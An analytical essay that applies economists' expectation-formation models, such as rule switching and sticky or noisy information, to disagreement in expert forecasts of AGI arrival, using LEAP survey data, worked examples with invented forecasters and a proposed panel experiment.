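The heuristic switching model, in which people change rules because the rules' scores change, does not easily explain a forecaster whose rule only AGI could change. A few searches of preprint archives and the web found no study that fits this model, or either of the information models, to AI timelines, but the searches were far from exhaustive and one may exist. Economists have applied switching models well outside finance. *Generalizing Heuristic Switching Models* cites papers on voting and on physical distancing in an epidemic, but none of the cited titles mentions forecasts of technology.

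Without such a study, the models' predictions can only be compared with AI surveys that researchers ran for other purposes. The worked examples in this comparison use invented forecasters, so they are illustrations rather than estimates.

### The models against the AI record

| | Spread at long horizons | Spread after a large public event | How long one person stays early or late | Effect of sharing information |
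|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky information | Near zero if there is a normal level to return to | Widens, then narrows | Until they update | Forecasts converge |
| Noisy information | Near zero if there is a normal level to return to | Hardly changes | Months | Forecasts converge |
| Different priors or models | Large | Widens if people trust recent data less | Years | Small |
| Strategic reporting | Depends on incentives | Depends on incentives | As long as the incentive lasts | Small |
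| Rule switching | As wide as the rules in use | Narrows or widens | Until their rule does badly | Small, unless people compare the rules' scores |
| AI record | Decades for AGI | Slightly more agreement among LEAP's experts | Unclear | Few people changed their minds |

Wide disagreement about the distant future counted against the information models for American growth, because growth returns to a normal level and news about the present soon stops affecting forecasts. AI has no normal level to return to, so differences in information about the present can keep long-range forecasts apart. Suppose Hana thinks AI-discovered drugs make up 2% of new drug sales today, Ivo thinks they make up 4%, and both expect the share to double every four years. Hana then expects 8% in eight years and Ivo expects 16%, so his forecast is still twice hers, even though they differ only in their information about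 the present.

LEAP's forecasts roughly fit this pattern. Murphy and colleagues report pooled forecasts for this question in which the 75th percentile is 6.2 times the 25th for 2027, 6.5 times for 2030 and 6.4 times for 2040. If the panellists had disagreed mainly about growth rates, the ratio should have risen with time. The comparison is rough, because a share of sales can't exceed 100% and the pooled figures include each panellist's own uncertainty. Still, although the horizon test favoured different priors over private information in economics, it can't distinguish between the two here.

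There is little evidence on how public events affect the spread in forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance by 2040, the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely answer had risen from 38% to 53%, so their views had moved somewhat closer together. Some experts may have been slower to update on the news and then caught up, or people may have switched to a forecasting rule that had been performing well. The two surveys were nine months apart, so they would not have shown a spread that widened just after an event and then narrowed.

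Sticky information can fail this kind of test even with monthly data. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) follows professional forecasts in the Blue Chip survey after news about oil prices. Under sticky information, forecasters should under-react most at first and then gradually catch up. The errors in the Blue Chip forecasts weren't larger in the early months, and a model in which forecasters extrapolate too much fitted the forecasts better.

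The same LEAP panellists provide the only large sample on persistence. Over the nine months, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer on the ten-level scale, but we can't tell from this figure whether the same people stayed optimistic. If the answers in each survey had a standard deviation of 0.63 levels, about 74% would have stayed within one level even if every person's second answer was unrelated to their first. If the standard deviation was 1 level, only 52% would have done so by chance, and the real figure would imply a correlation of about 0.6 between first and second answers.

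The information models do worst at predicting what happens when experts share information, since months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds. They could still be right if experts couldn't share their most important information, or if each expert thought the others knew less. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about machines with subjective experience, AI research and policy experts guessed that their group's median probability of such machines by 2040 was 32%, when it was actually 50%. One interpretation is that these experts thought they had special insight, which would give them little reason to move towards a colleague's forecast. But the mistake isn't universal, since the philosophers and scientists in the survey guessed their own group's median to within two percentage points.

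The switching model has a simpler explanation for the disagreement in the tournament. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on those questions. If each group stands for one rule in the model, the rules have nearly equal scores, so even people who respond strongly to scores have no reason to switch. The participants couldn't have known these results in 2022, so this better explains why the groups might still disagree today than why they disagreed then.

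### Two trend rules and a shared error

Suppose half of a group expects AI's time horizon to double every seven months, and the other half expects it to double every four. Over the next year it doubles three times, as the four-month forecasters expected. The seven-month forecasters expected 12/7, or about 1.71, doublings, so their forecast was too low by 1.29.

If a rule's performance is minus its squared error, the four-month rule scores 0 and the seven-month rule scores −1.65. With an intensity of choice of 1, and everyone reconsidering,

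share using the four-month rule = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.65)) = 84%

Both rules now start from the same new measurement. For a target seven doublings away, the four-month rule predicts arrival in 28 months and the seven-month rule in 49, a difference of 21 months. The standard deviation of the forecasts is 21 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of forecasters using the four-month rule. It is 7.7 months after switching and would have been 10.5 months if nobody had switched.

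A year earlier, the same target was ten doublings away, and the two dates were 30 months apart, with a standard deviation of 15 months. The standard deviation fell by 7.3 months over the year, 4.5 because the target got closer and only 2.8 because people switched. An economist who saw only the published dates could easily attribute the whole decline to switching.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the narrowing is.

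| Change to the example | Share using the four-month rule after the year | Standard deviation without switching (months) | Standard deviation with switching (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Intensity of choice is 0.1 | 54% | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Intensity of choice is 5 | Over 99.9% | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| Only a tenth of people reconsider | 53% | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| The horizon really doubles every five months | 53% | 10.5 | 10.5 |
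| The four-month rule starts with 10% of the group | 84% | 6.3 | 7.7 |

Switching between rules narrows the spread a lot only when one rule is clearly more accurate and most people both reconsider their rule and give weight to accuracy when choosing. If the true doubling time is five months, both rules are wrong by similar amounts, and the group stays split.

In the last row, switching widens the spread. The group mostly agrees when nine people in ten use the losing rule. It becomes more divided as people leave that rule, and starts to agree again only once more than half have moved. A surprise that vindicates a small minority can therefore increase disagreement among people who are all learning from it. If only a tenth of people reconsider each year, this widening could last several years.

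### Why two trends can't produce decades

The two rules' dates differ by three months for every doubling that remains, so they would differ by ten years only if the target were 40 doublings away. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, 40 doublings would lead to a task that takes a person nearly nine billion working years. By comparison, the middle 70% of answers about high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' 2023 survey covered 43 years.

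Forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon AGI requires, but adding this disagreement still doesn't produce a gap of decades. Suppose some people in each group think the required horizon is a thousand times longer than the others do, which adds ten doublings. The earliest date is still 28 months away, and the latest, 17 doublings at seven months each, is just under ten years away. The range is now 7.6 years, which is a serious disagreement.

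If the second group expected time horizons to double only every 78 months, it would date the original target about 43 years later than the first group. But that forecasting rule predicts only 0.15 doublings in a year when three took place. At an intensity of choice of 1, only about one user in 3,000 would keep using it. The rule could remain common if people barely responded to errors, since at an intensity of 0.1, 31% of the group would keep using it. Economists' estimates for real markets are sometimes that low, so we can't rule this out, though few people who follow time horizons can have expected such slow doubling.

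LEAP's answers suggest a more realistic way to combine good short-run forecasts with distant dates, which is to expect growth to slow after the short run. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling every seven months, but to reach only eight hours by 2030. That later growth is only 1.2 doublings, each taking between 29 and 39 months.

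If that slower pace continued, the 80% horizon would reach one working year between about 2049 and 2057. The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, falls within that range. This may be a coincidence, because these are medians of separate answers and nobody asked the panellists whether AGI needs a one-year horizon. But a rule with fast progress now and a sharp slowdown later would predict almost the same result for 2026 as a constant seven-month doubling time. Forecast errors in 2026 therefore could not distinguish the two rules, even though their dates for a one-year horizon are about 20 years apart.

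### A rule that makes no short-run prediction

Some forecasters use rules that don't involve time horizons at all. Epoch AI describes doubt about benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who at the time expected AGI decades later than Lifland did. Two people who differ in this way could predict the same benchmark results for next year and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

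The example can also include a third group, as large as each of the others. Its members expect AGI in 40 years because they think changes of this size take about that long, and they have no opinion on next year's time horizon. With this group included, the standard deviation between forecasters is 17.4 years, and nearly all of it comes from the distance between the third group and everyone else.

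After the year ends, the switching formula requires a score for all three rules, but the third rule produced no forecast, so an economist has to decide how to handle the missing score.

| Treatment of the 40-year rule | Share using four-month rule | Share using seven-month rule | Share using 40-year rule | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone switches | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17.4 years |
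| Its users stay where they are | 56% | 11% | 33% | 17.6 years |
| It scores 0, as if it had made no error | 46% | 9% | 46% | 18.6 years |
| It gets the average of the other two scores | 61% | 12% | 27% | 16.6 years |

Leaving the users where they are seems most natural, since nothing has contradicted their rule. Under this treatment, the two trend groups move most of the way towards agreement, but the overall spread rises slightly. Scoring the rule at 0 rewards it for making no prediction, and it gains as many users as the rule that was exactly right. The third treatment takes some users away, but only because the economist assigned the rule an error it didn't make.

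In the version where its users stay put, the middle 70% of dates runs from about two years away to 40. This is close to the range in the 2023 survey, but the match is weak evidence for the example because the 40 years and the equal group sizes were chosen freely. The example does show that a large spread needs only one durable rule with a late date. If the third group shrank to 10% of forecasters, the standard deviation would still be 11 years, but the middle 70% of dates would cover only 21 months. Two accurate summaries of the same group could therefore give opposite impressions of how much its members disagree.

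The third group should still respond somewhat to evidence. Suppose one of its members gives a 10% chance that AGI will come soon. She thinks a year of very fast benchmark progress is certain if AGI is close and has a 50% chance if it isn't. One such year doubles her odds, which raises the 10% to 18% but hardly moves her median. After four consecutive years like this, assuming each counts as separate evidence, she would give early AGI a 64% chance, and her median would move decades earlier.

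So her median date can stay the same for years while her probabilities change, and an economist who records only medians would wrongly conclude that she was ignoring the evidence. Erdil's revisions show that people with this sort of view do respond to evidence.

### What makes the models hard to estimate

The most obvious obstacle to testing expectations models on AI timelines is that AGI, as most forecasters define it, hasn't arrived. The usual test for slow updating, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also describes, requires forecast errors, and there are none yet for AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

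Errors on nearer-term questions can substitute for errors in AI timelines, but forecasters disagree about which questions matter. In the 2025 forecasting survey, AI revenue exceeded expectations while SWE-bench scores fell short, so people who followed only one of the two would have drawn opposite lessons. An economist who scores every forecaster against the same results may therefore mistake a sensible forecaster who follows different results for a stubborn one.

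People also interpret the same result in opposite ways. In the explanations that Murphy and colleagues collected, one expert thought that progress since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress of roughly the same period "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow within five years. A rule can't be tested unless it specifies what counts as a surprise.

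Few forecasters write down the rule they use. Epoch AI found that 33 of the 421 people in the 2025 survey explained their revenue forecast. Of those explanations, 22 were too vague to tell even whether the forecaster meant a yearly rate or a full year's total, and some cited "previous trends" without naming any.

Guessing which rule an expert uses from their forecast works poorly with so few answers. Suppose people report their rule's prediction plus a personal error with a standard deviation of one doubling. Someone whose one-year forecast exactly matches the four-month rule then still has a 30% chance of using the seven-month rule. Branch could tolerate this ambiguity because he had about 130,000 answers on inflation, whereas LEAP has 339 experts.

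Surveys that draw a new sample each time, such as AI Impacts', can't distinguish newcomers who use a different rule from earlier respondents who switched rules.

The outcomes can also be unreliable. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, so a survey question about that category was never resolved. Epoch AI corrected its published OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so a forecast of 70% went from being too high to too low.

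Economists can't simply use parameters estimated in laboratory experiments. In the experiments that Anufriev and Hommes analysed, participants' forecasts set the price, so when a group expected a trend to continue, their forecasts helped make it continue. Forecasts of AGI can also affect AI, for instance by attracting investment, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the problems with current methods. But the effect is slow and indirect. A thousand people expecting AGI in 2028 don't make it arrive then, so there is less reason to expect their forecasts to converge than those in the experiments.

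### A feasible test

A proper test needs the same people throughout, and LEAP already has most of what such a test requires. It surveys its panel monthly, and in its first three surveys experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each one and wrote explanations averaging 92 words. It mostly lacks repeated questions. The Forecasting Research Institute first collected updates to an earlier question in the spring 2026 survey, and that question was about AI's impact, not the date of AGI.

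At the start, each panellist would give 10%, 50% and 90% dates for AGI under one fixed definition, with "never" allowed. They would then state their rule as conditional forecasts, such as what their median will be if METR's 80% horizon is 6 hours at the end of next year, and what it will be if the horizon is 24 hours. A panellist whose median later moves by the amount they announced has applied their rule, while one whose median moves by much more has probably changed the rule or learned something else in the meantime.

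Everyone would also answer the same short-run questions, which forecasters with early and late dates should choose together. Questions only about time horizons would suit forecasters who extrapolate trends. Others might propose questions about company revenue, the share of a particular job that AI does without supervision, or a household robot's performance. The organisers would need to name a backup source for each answer in advance, in case a benchmark disappears or METR's tasks become too easy.

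The questions should cover about a year. In the two-rule example, the slower rule misses by 1.29 doublings over a year but by only 0.32 over three months. The three-month squared error is a sixteenth as large, so at an intensity of choice of 1 the faster rule's share would reach only 53%. Organisers who want quarterly results could ask a new one-year question each quarter, and one would resolve every quarter after the first year. The forecast periods would overlap, so the results wouldn't be fully independent evidence.

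After each result, panellists would give their AGI dates again in response to an identically worded question, because wording strongly affects forecasts in this field. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. A small random group should also answer twice within a few weeks when nothing has resolved, to show how much the dates change without new results.

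The most useful addition would be an experiment within the panel. After each result, a random half of the panellists would see how well every stated rule had predicted it, and the other half would see only the result. In the tournament, people shared arguments and forecasts but had no scores to compare. If scores change minds, the first half should abandon inaccurate rules more often than the second. If people disagree because of fixed priors, the two halves should behave alike. If they disagree because some haven't kept up with the news, the forecast dates should converge in both halves once everyone has seen the result.

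One round of results probably wouldn't be enough to show whether seeing the scores makes panellists change rules. Suppose 150 panellists use a rule that keeps losing, and 75 of them see the scores. If a tenth of those who see the scores and still use the rule reconsider after each result, and 84% of those who reconsider drop it, about six would switch after the first result. If 3% of the other 75 switch anyway, that is about two people, and a difference of four could easily be luck. After eight results, which would take just under three years, the totals would be about 38 and 16 (ignoring anyone who switches back), and that difference would be hard to explain by chance.

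The panel would have to keep its members that long. Half of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament in four months, and those who leave might be the ones whose rules are doing badly. Paying people to stay would help, as would asking those who leave for one last forecast.

Some panellists may say at the start that no result short of AGI itself would change their date. The test can't show whether they are right, but counting them and recording their dates would give the first direct estimate of how much of the spread would remain even if everyone else switched to whichever rule was producing the best forecasts.
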